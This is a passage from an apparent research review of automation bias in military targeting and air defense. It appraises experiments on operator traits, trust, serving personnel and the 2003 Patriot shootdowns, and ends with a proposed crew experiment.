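### Sample size, training and feedback

A large sample makes it possible to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.7-point effect of describing an AI as thoroughly tested, an experiment would need about 10,000 decisions under each description, even if every decision came from a different person. An experiment with 24 students making ten decisions each would have 240 in total. The nine-country survey had about 40,000 decisions with AI advice, but a large sample doesn't solve the problem that respondents were mostly guessing.

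Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by saying that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The West Point results are a strong reason to expect a difference. Cadets with no more practice than the public did far better, and trained crews should do better still because they already know what the aircraft look like. People who are more accurate without an aid should give its advice less weight.

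Survey respondents also have nothing else to watch while they look at one aircraft and then read one message. Drone pilots and tank gunners in the simulators had to divide their attention, and much of the harm from faulty aids came from what they stopped watching. The survey designs also require a first answer before the advice appears, which rules out what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias.

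The lack of feedback could distort the results in either direction. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that participants in typical experiments on trust in machines learn how well they and the machine are performing. With feedback, people would probably have soon realized that advice correct half the time was useless. But ten or twelve trials with such an aid can't produce the habit of not checking that develops when an aid is right for weeks. These surveys may therefore exaggerate how much operators would defer to a bad aid and underestimate how much they would defer to a good one. Feedback is also scarce in some real operations, since a crew may never learn who was in a building it attacked.

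None of the three experiments measured omission errors, because the adviser never left a target unmarked. Kahn and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. A survey could measure such errors by telling respondents that the AI marks enemy aircraft, leaving some enemy aircraft unmarked, and letting respondents revise their answers in every round. It would also need a comparison group without AI advice.

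## Who is more susceptible

Average error rates don't reflect the large differences between people. In both Skitka's flight-monitoring task and the Sandia experiments, some participants accepted nearly all of the aid's wrong advice and others accepted almost none. If a test could identify in advance the people who tend to accept bad advice, armed forces could use it to choose operators or decide who needs extra training.

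### Measuring traits and errors

Researchers usually give participants a memory test or a questionnaire, then a task with an aid that sometimes fails. They either correlate the scores with task performance or split participants at the median score and compare the two halves.

Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, reviewed this research for the US Air Force and found small samples and varying results. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.30, most experiments of this size will miss it, and those that find it will overestimate it. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 85 participants. Splitting participants at the median makes a correlation even harder to detect, because it treats someone just above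 the median the same as the top scorer. This typically reduces a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.32.

Bias is hard to separate from skill, even with a large sample. Suppose two people make ideal use of an aid that flags 80% of targets and 20% of non-targets. If one has a d′ of 1 and the other, more skilled, has a d′ of 2, the first should follow 81% of the aid's false alerts and the second only 38%. A test of skill at spotting targets would therefore appear to predict automation bias, although neither person is biased. To rule this out, researchers need to know how well each person does without the aid.

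### Attention and spatial ability

In *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, Chen examined whether *attentional control*, the ability to focus and shift attention, affects how people respond to faulty cueing. The 24 students who used the false-alarm-prone or miss-prone gunnery aid rated their own attentional control on a 21-item questionnaire, and Chen split them into high and low groups at the median score.

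| Task | Students with low scores | Students with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hostile soldiers | Better with the false-alarm-prone aid | Similar with both aids |
| Detecting civilians, whom the aid never cued | Similar with both aids | Better with the miss-prone aid |
| Finding targets with the robot | Better with the false-alarm-prone aid | Better with the miss-prone aid |

According to Chen, students with low scores depended on the aid because they found it hard to do several tasks at once. They did well when it cued every hostile soldier because they followed its alerts, but did badly when it missed eight in ten because they also trusted it when it gave no alert. Students with high scores doubted the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts and kept looking for soldiers that the miss-prone aid had not cued.

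The interaction for hostile soldiers was large (F(1,16) = 7.4). It explains about 32% of the variation left after removing the other effects in the analysis, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 66%. The degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis also divided students by spatial ability, which would make eight groups averaging three people each. The interaction for civilians (F(1,16) = 3.6) isn't statistically significant, but the paper presents it as if it were.

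The low scorers may have had trouble with the miss-prone aid simply because they had to find most of the soldiers themselves while controlling a robot. People who divide their attention poorly would probably have missed many of the soldiers without any aid, but the experiment had no unaided condition to test this.

Chen also concludes that only people with low attentional control depend too much on an aid when they are busy. Among students whose aid was prone to misses, those with low attentional control scores missed more soldiers when they had to steer the robot than when they only watched its video (F(1,6) = 7.1), while the performance of those with high scores was fairly stable. But there were only seven students in the low-scoring group and five in the high-scoring group, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant.

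*Spatial ability*, which Chen measured with tests such as comparing rotated cubes, had a more consistent effect. Students with high spatial ability detected more hostile soldiers in both of Chen's experiments. When the gunnery aid was perfect, students with low spatial ability steered the robot as well as the others. When the aid was prone to false alarms, the gap between the two groups in detecting hostile soldiers was especially large. Chen attributes this gap to the extra visual scanning that the false alerts required. Spatial ability therefore seems to help people find targets and check alerts, but there is little sign that it changes how much they trust the aid.

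People who play more video games tend to do better with automation. Brady and colleagues combined the available studies and found an average correlation of 0.30. Studies usually measure how much people play rather than how well. The reason for the correlation is unclear. Brady and colleagues doubt that gaming improves mental abilities, because much of the evidence compares heavy players with people who never play, and these groups may have differed from the start. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis that found no evidence that gaming changes cognitive ability. Having operators play more games is therefore unlikely to protect them from an aid's errors.

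### Working memory

*Working memory* is the ability to hold and use information for a short time. It could help people catch an aid's errors, because checking a recommendation often requires remembering one option while examining another.

Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin had participants do a targeting task with aids that made more or less of the decision for them, an experiment their research group summarizes in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (catlab, 2016). Aids that made more of the decision helped more when they were right and did more harm when they were wrong. The harm was greatest for people with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation more.

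People who are less able to compare the options should give the aid's advice more weight, so their extra trust is a bias only if it is greater than the difference in ability justifies.

Other evidence comes from simulated air defense. Parasuraman and colleagues, in their 2012 paper on the artillery task, cite a 2010 experiment by Ewart de Visser and others in which working memory predicted how effectively people used automation. In *Statistical modelling of networked human-automation performance using working memory capacity* (Ahmed, de Visser and colleagues, 2014), people supervised several drones. Their workload and the quality of the messages they received affected their performance, and the size of both effects depended on working memory. *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles* (McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in two-person teams,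 average spatial working memory predicted team performance better than other measures of working memory did. De Visser, Shaw and Parasuraman worked on all three studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

In *Mitigating Effects of Working Memory Constraints on Automation Use through Interface Redesign*, Saqer (2015) found that working memory and related abilities correlated with performance on an air-defense task but did not predict how much people used the automation. The share of time people spent looking at the automation's messages did predict how much they used it. Saqer then added a chime and a flicker to draw attention to the messages, but people looked at them no more than before and used the automation less.

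Saqer's result may be compatible with the others. If good working memory helps people keep track of aircraft, people who have it will perform better with or without an aid, even if they depend on the aid as much as anyone else. Only Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin's experiment links working memory specifically to the harm from wrong recommendations. *Paying Attention to Trust*, a study of attention control and attitudes toward automation, describes the research on working memory as mixed.

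### One gene in the artillery task

Parasuraman and colleagues looked for a biological cause of these differences in the gene for dopamine beta hydroxylase (DBH), an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Both substances carry signals between brain cells and affect working memory. The researchers expected people with variants linked to low enzyme activity, and so to relatively more dopamine, to cope better with wrong advice.

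They genotyped 795 people and selected 50 with variants linked to low enzyme activity and 50 with variants linked to high activity. These were the two groups in the artillery experiment:

| Correct engagements | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| 80% reliable aid, recommendation right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 80% reliable aid, recommendation wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

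On the 40 wrong recommendations, participants in the low-activity group averaged between five and six errors, and those in the high-activity group averaged about ten (F(1,98) = 13.28). The two groups did about equally well without an aid, so a general difference in skill can't easily explain the gap. The low-activity group checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often as the high-activity group, but checked correct ones no more often. This suggests they were better at noticing when something was wrong, not more suspicious of the aid in general.

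The difference between the groups explains 12% of the variation in accuracy after wrong recommendations, but this figure exaggerates the gene's importance because the researchers chose people with opposite variants. If these 100 participants were the only ones of the 795 with these combinations of variants, and everyone else would have scored midway between the two groups, the gene would explain less than 2% of the variation among all 795.

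Many studies of this period tested one or two candidate genes in samples too small to detect realistic effects reliably. Chance findings could look like large effects, and studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. Later studies with very large samples found that a single common variant usually explains far less than 1% of the variation in a mental ability. Parasuraman and colleagues note that meta-analyses had found weak and inconsistent links between another dopamine-related gene, COMT, and working memory.

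The DBH experiment also has weaknesses. The frequency of gene variants differs between populations, and the paper does not report participants' ancestry, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some of the paper's statistics don't match their descriptions. For example, the paper describes an overall difference in accuracy between the groups as not significant, but the published F(1,98) of 4.1 just passes the usual threshold. The researchers did not test participants' working memory, so they could not check their preferred explanation. They asked for replication, preferably in larger samples, before anyone used genes to select or train operators. Brady and colleagues' review of operator aptitudes, published eight years later, does not include genes.

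### Who trusts and who errs

Personality seems to predict how much people say they trust an aid better than it predicts whether they catch the aid's errors. Brady and colleagues found that agreeable and conscientious people reported more trust in automation, as did people who expected automation to perform very well. Trust ratings were almost uncorrelated with the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all, though this belief predicts how far trust falls after an error. High expectations also predicted fighter pilots' trust in a system that automatically prevents crashes into the ground.

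People who report more trust in an aid don't always depend on it more. Chen's student participants with low attentional control appeared to depend on the aid more than those with high control, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Brady and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which conscientious people relied on automation less when their workload was high, and did worse as a result.

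In the artillery experiment, people who trusted the aid more checked it less (a correlation of −0.64). But participants rated their trust after using the aid, so those who had checked its recommendations and found errors had good reason to trust it less. The correlation is also probably stronger than it would be in a random sample, because the researchers chose two contrasting groups. A trust rating taken before the task would be more useful for prediction, though it may soon be out of date as people see how the aid performs.

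Questionnaires on *complacency potential* try to measure a general tendency to check automation too little. Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published the first widely used scale in 1993, with questions about everyday devices such as cash machines. A 2019 scale by Stephanie Merritt and colleagues separates attitudes toward using automation to reduce workload from attitudes toward monitoring it. In their validation study, only the monitoring questions were related to complacency, which they measured by asking people what they would do in hypothetical situations. This is weak evidence that the scale can predict whether a busy operator will overlook an unmarked missile launcher. Brady and colleagues could not calculate an average correlation between any trait and complacency because too few studies had measured comparable outcomes.

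Expertise doesn't make people immune, since Parasuraman and colleagues cite research that found automation bias in pilots as well as novices. Knowledge of AI may not protect people either, because it did not predict errors in the West Point comparison.

### Selecting and training operators

The strongest correlations in Brady and colleagues' review are between mental abilities and overall performance with automation. The last column of this table shows how useful each measure would be for selection, assuming scores are normally distributed.

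| Measure | Correlation with performance | Variation explained | Above-median scorers who would perform above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability | 0.52 | 27% | 67% |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Attentional control | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |
| Video-game experience | 0.30 | 9% | 60% |

Tests of spatial ability or working memory would misjudge about a third of individuals. Choosing people at random would misjudge half, so the tests could still improve the average performance of a large group of operators. Brady and colleagues suggest that working memory could be especially useful for selection, and that US military test batteries probably already include suitable tests.

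These figures describe overall performance, most of which may depend on how well people do when the aid is right, so they don't show that the tests would identify people prone to automation bias. A person with good spatial ability could find more targets than average and still accept a wrong recommendation as readily as anyone else.

Brady and colleagues also recommend studying whether tests of multitasking and monitoring predict performance with autonomous systems. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examines multitasking in simulated air traffic control with imperfect automation.

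If Chen's findings hold up, armed forces could adjust the aid to the operator instead of rejecting operators with low attentional control. They could set a lower alert threshold for these operators, who did better with false alarms than with misses, and a higher one for those with high attentional control. But results from 24 students are too uncertain to justify setting a weapon's alert threshold this way. None of these studies tested whether people with particular scores benefit more from training, so they are no better a basis for choosing whom to train.

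Few of the samples were military. Chen tested college students, the participants in the gene study were aged 18 to 28, and the fighter pilots' results concern trust rather than errors. The tests would probably also predict performance less well among military operators, who differ less from one another because they have already passed aptitude tests. If that selection had reduced the spread of working-memory scores to 70% of the general population's, the correlation of 0.43 would fall to about 0.32, and only about 60% of the operators with above-median scores would perform above the median.

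## Experiments with serving operators and the question of combat

Unlike the students in most of these experiments, serving operators have trained for months or years, they know a particular system, and their mistakes can kill people. A few researchers have tested serving personnel, usually only a small number of them because soldiers have little free time.

### Drone operators with a target aid

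Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 US Army drone operators with an average of about six years' experience. The operators used the Army's training simulator for Shadow and Gray Eagle drone crews. For an hour, each operator controlled the camera of a Gray Eagle circling at 10,000 feet and searched a crowded civilian area for an important target. Meanwhile, an aid gave the grid locations of supposed enemy armored personnel carriers. Before each alert disappeared, the operator had to look at the location and report whether a vehicle was there. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the rest, and its errors were alerts where there was no vehicle.

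The researchers wanted to establish that the less accurate aid would lower trust, so that they could later study how fatigue changes the effect. Neither of their two trust questionnaires showed a difference. (For one of them they give t(20) = 3.0 and p = .77, which are incompatible. A t of 0.30 would fit both the p-value and the small effect they describe.)

This is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter to experienced operators. The researchers had planned to test 34 people, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. With 11 in each group, they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected, a difference of one standard deviation. Their results are compatible with a difference almost that large.

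Fatigue seemed to increase the effect of an aid's accuracy on operators' trust. All the operators came to the laboratory after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Among those who felt most tired, trust in the two aids differed by 5.0 points, compared with 0.4 among those who felt least tired. Wilson and colleagues link this to a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in which sleep-deprived people were more sensitive to an aid's failures. But the analysis divided 22 people into six groups, and operators rated their fatigue after the mission, so struggling with a poor aid could have tired them.

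The researchers also recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggested targets, but published no results for use of the aid or for errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often experienced operators reported vehicles that weren't there, or whether the alerts drew their attention away from the main search, as cueing did with Chen's tank gunners.

### Stated trust and actual use

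A later study from the same laboratory, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, did measure use of the automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 Army aviators did four tasks at once, including tracking a target and answering radio calls. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% or 90% reliable, depending on the trial.

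Neither the aviators' general trust in automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how long they left it on. They also used it about equally at both levels of reliability. (The paper calls the time with automation on "reliance" and the acceptance of a prompt "compliance", which are not Meyer's meanings.)

With 17 people, a correlation between trust and use would need to be about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a correlation of 0.31, which Wiczorek and Meyer found among students, would probably have been missed. The reliability result is also hard to apply to targeting. Each trial lasted only five minutes, and the less reliable automation was slower and less precise but did not give wrong advice, so the aviators could not make commission errors.

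The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher, which fits the idea that busy people depend more on automation. They scored about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time the automation was on, but did not find the work easier, perhaps because they kept watching the tasks they had handed over.

### Robotic vehicles with live ammunition

In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, fired live ammunition from robotic combat vehicles that they controlled from inside other vehicles. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores of four crews in seven engagements each. Three crews together reached the qualifying score in 20 of their 21 engagements. The fourth and least experienced crew qualified in only three of seven because it was slow to identify and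 fire at targets.

The soldiers did not trust the vehicles much. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 and gunners at 3.5. Even after substantial training, soldiers did many tasks by hand. This apparent disuse may have been sensible, because the vehicles were at an early stage of development, had technical faults, and could drive only slowly in autonomous mode. Brewer and colleagues report no error rates for the technology and had no comparison group without it, so their trial can't show whether the soldiers trusted it too little.

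The study suggests how trust might spread within a crew. Gunners considered the autonomous driving poor although they never used it, and the researchers suspect that the operators' opinions influenced them. If so, one member's bad experience with an aid could lead others to neglect it, or one member's confidence could lead them to stop checking it. The researchers also analyzed what crews said during four runs. Words about seeing and hearing made up 6% to 8% of most conversations but about 4% in the run with the lowest score. Crews that describe what they see may give one another more chances to notice a wrong identification, though four runs are too few to establish a pattern.

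### The claim to be first

Three earlier experiments tested participants who were closer to real operators than West Point cadets are, so Kahn and colleagues' description of their West Point survey as "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population" is too broad. In 2003, Kogler gave 12 military police soldiers an identification aid that was sometimes wrong. In 2005, St John and colleagues examined whether 27 Navy users overlooked threats that an algorithm had dimmed on their screens. In 2017, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson gave soldiers an aid that detected one type of target better than another.

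The West Point survey measured how often people change their answer after wrong advice, and none of those experiments measured quite the same thing. Kahn and her co-authors could more safely claim to have compared this type of commission error among cadets and civilians doing the same task. They recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, whose age and experience might make them more or less prone to bias.

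### How combat differs from the laboratory

Conditions in an experiment differ from those in combat, even for serving personnel. The table shows how each difference is likely to affect the chance of an error when the aid fails.

| Condition in combat | Omission errors | Commission errors | Closest experimental test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid rarely fails | More | More | Matzen and colleagues: aids that were 70% to 90% accurate, with mixed results |
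| Few contacts are hostile | More | Fewer | Monfort and colleagues: fewer tanks, but with a less reliable aid |
| Operators have long training | Fewer, if they practice with failures | Fewer, if they practice with failures | Skitka: instruction about both errors reduced only commission errors |
| Lives are at stake | Probably fewer | Depends on which mistake the crew fears more | Kogler: live ammunition, but the same stakes for everyone |
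| Operators are tired | More | Unclear | Reichenbach and colleagues: sleep loss in a fault-management task |
| Several people share the decision | Fewer, if each checks independently | Fewer, if each checks independently | Skitka: pairs did no better than individuals |
| Rules of engagement limit who may fire | Little change in detection, but more missed chances to fire | Fewer, if someone outside the crew must approve | Lorenz and colleagues: approval compared with a veto, in fault management |
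| Feedback is scarce | More, if the aid gets worse unnoticed | More with a bad aid, fewer with a good one | Wiczorek and Meyer: feedback compared with none, in sorting products |

Rare failures probably matter most. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. But in the Sandia results, only qualified workers missed more unmarked targets with the 90% aid than with the 70% one; other workers missed about the same share with both. Even the 90% aid failed far more often than a military system that goes weeks without an obvious mistake.

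An operator can miss a larger share of an aid's failures and still make far fewer errors overall if the aid fails less often. For example, an operator might err in 40% of failures with an aid that is 90% reliable, and in 80% with one that is 99.5% reliable. In 1,000 contacts, the first aid's failures would lead to 40 errors and the second's to four.

An operator who seldom meets an enemy should be slow to call a contact hostile. This caution will lead the operator to miss more of the enemies that the aid leaves unflagged, but it should also protect against false alerts. In the earlier base-rate example, an ideal operator followed 57% of false alerts when half of the contacts were hostile, but only 4% when one in twenty were. Real crews may not adjust this much if they trained on scenarios with many enemies.

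High stakes give people a reason to check, but they can push the decision either way. A crew afraid of shooting down a friendly aircraft will hesitate over a "hostile" label, while a crew that believes a missile is coming toward it may fire before checking. The soldiers in Kogler's experiment fired live ammunition but were not under fire themselves.

Rules of engagement can also have unexpected effects. Lorenz's experiment suggested that people check an automated aid more carefully when it will act unless they veto it. But vetoing takes time, and a crew facing a ballistic missile may have almost none.

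These differences don't all affect error rates in the same way, so experiments with students could overestimate or underestimate the error rates of real crews. They may also overestimate one of the two kinds of error and underestimate the other. An air-defense crew on a quiet night might be more likely than a student to overlook an unflagged missile, but less likely to shoot at a wrongly labeled airliner.

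### How far the results carry over

The main reason to expect automation bias in combat is that researchers have found it in very different people and tasks, including students in Skitka's experiments, pilots in Mosier's engine simulation and people reading medical scans. Professional skill evidently doesn't prevent it.

Some of the causes are also hard to remove by motivating operators. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, an Army Research Laboratory guide for people who design and run air-defense systems, cite research on *vigilance*, the ability to stay attentive to a display on which little happens. Even highly motivated operators struggle to watch such a display effectively for more than about half an hour. Hawley and his colleagues warn that requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write entries without thinking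 about what they mean.

These similarities support the general conclusion that people sometimes miss an aid's errors they could have caught, but they don't establish an error rate for a particular crew. Wrong advice misled people less than a third as often in the artillery task as in Skitka's flight-monitoring task. If two laboratory tasks differ that much, neither is a good guide to what would happen in a missile battery.

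Critics can also point to the artificial conditions. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of every 100 events, the Tomahawk students had an hour and a half of training, and the students in the slide experiments risked a few dollars in cafeteria coupons. An operator who has used a system for years may know that it confuses two types of aircraft or gives false tracks in certain weather. The expert operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear plant simulator showed no lumberjack effect, though other researchers dispute that test.

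Serving operators seem wary of automation in several cases. St John's Navy users checked the dimmed aircraft, and the Fort Carson soldiers preferred manual control. Wilson and colleagues mention that Army operators of the Shadow drone reject its highly reliable automatic landing system and land by hand, although manual landing requires a complicated checklist and increases the risk of error. Disuse may therefore be at least as common as misuse among people who can choose how much to use an aid.

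But experience protects operators only if it exposes them to the system's faults and their commanders let them act on what they learn. The history of the Patriot missile system shows that neither condition is guaranteed.

### What the Patriot shootdowns add

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot air-defense system as an engineering psychologist. Patriot fires only if a person authorizes it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it has to distinguish missiles from many other objects, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

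Ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to direct each step of an engagement, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent. It then reduced its crews' training and experience and expected them to trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and operators moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Although they were professionals, many had little chance to learn when the system was likely to be wrong.

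In 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile of the type that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. The F-18 shootdown was more complicated:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. The system stayed in automatic mode.
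2. Electromagnetic interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
3. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement.
4. Because the units below him were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F-18 instead.

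The Tornado case resembles a commission error if the crew had contrary evidence and time to consider it. The F-18 case fits the definition poorly because, in Hawley's account, the system never labeled the F-18 as a threat and the officer didn't mean to fire at anything. He either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot.

An Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. His own account may have the same problem, since he describes the accidents as "waiting to happen" and recalls a colleague saying that his 1992 paper had predicted them. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994) did address human control of these systems nine years before the shootdowns,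 but a general warning about automation would have seemed correct after many different accidents.

Hawley emphasizes training, command climate and unwarranted trust. Ding (2024) examines the same shootdowns but emphasizes decisions about software development, particularly the disconnect between Army users and the contractors who wrote Patriot's software. Ding also examines the *Vincennes*, which Kahn and colleagues treat as an example of people rejecting a computer's correct answer. These explanations can all be partly right. The F-18 might have survived if any one of the interference, the standby arrangement, the ambiguous order or the automatic mode had been absent. But the accident happened only once, with all of these causes present, so no one can remove one and observe the result.

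An accident also cannot show how often crews make a particular mistake. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, but this leaves out the false tracks on which crews correctly held fire. If there were 98 of those, crews would have fired on 2% of the system's mistakes, and if there were none, on all of them. The count does show that an aid's failures can be a small share of the tracks it processes but a large share of the cases in which someone fires.

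The inquiry adds conditions that few experimenters would think to include, such as a standby arrangement that changes the meaning of a routine order. It also raises the question of who is to blame when operators rely too much on a system. Kahn and colleagues argue that the organization is at fault, rather than a biased operator, if its procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than the algorithm's accuracy warrants. An experiment could test this by telling some crews to trust the system and others to question it, with everything else kept the same.

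The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added more oversight of decisions to fire. The Air Force had already withdrawn Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense, after the second shootdown. Patriot units did not fire again in that war, so the rule coincided with an end to wrong engagements. But it could also have prevented necessary ones, because outside approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. According to Hawley, that risk was not tested because no more missiles came.

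### An experiment that would narrow the gap

A better experiment would use qualified crews in a simulator of their own system, with mostly harmless traffic. Researchers could assign the crews at random to three groups:

- Crews in the first group would identify aircraft without the aid's classifications.
- Crews in the second would have an aid that was always right until the final sessions.
- Crews in the third would have an aid that made occasional mistakes throughout.

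Near the end, every crew would face the same two difficult contacts in separate sessions. One would be a friendly aircraft that the aid labeled hostile, and the other a hostile aircraft that it failed to flag. The evidence needed to identify each aircraft would stay on the screen long enough for the crew to check it. Half the crews would face the friendly aircraft first and half the hostile one, because noticing one failure could make a crew more careful about the next.

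Comparing the first two groups would show how much harm the aid did when it failed, and comparing the last two would show whether a long run of correct advice made that harm worse. The unaided crews' results would also show how hard the contacts were, and so how much crews should rely on the aid. At 15 seconds per contact, crews would see 4,800 contacts in five four-hour sessions, giving them time to form habits that a student can't form in an hour.

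Each crew would provide only one unspoiled observation, its response to the first failure. If the aid raised the error rate from 25% to 75%, as in Mosier's engine simulation, then among crews that met the same contact first, about 15 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it raised the rate only to 50%, each group would need about 58. Half of the crews would meet each contact first, so testing both kinds of error would take twice as many crews.

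Recruiting that many volunteers would be hard. None of the drone operators whom Wilson and colleagues approached would take part on a day off, and Bryant found exercise organizers reluctant to change their plans for a controlled comparison. Building the experiment into simulator training that crews already must complete would avoid some of these problems. Researchers still couldn't reproduce the fear of being killed or of killing a friend, but they could vary fatigue, feedback and the rules for firing.

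The Army's operational tests of new Patriot software are a possible setting for such an experiment. Hawley reports that crews in these tests still have incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events depart from the script. Comparing these crews with others who faced the same tracks without the system's classifications would show how many of those incidents the automation causes.
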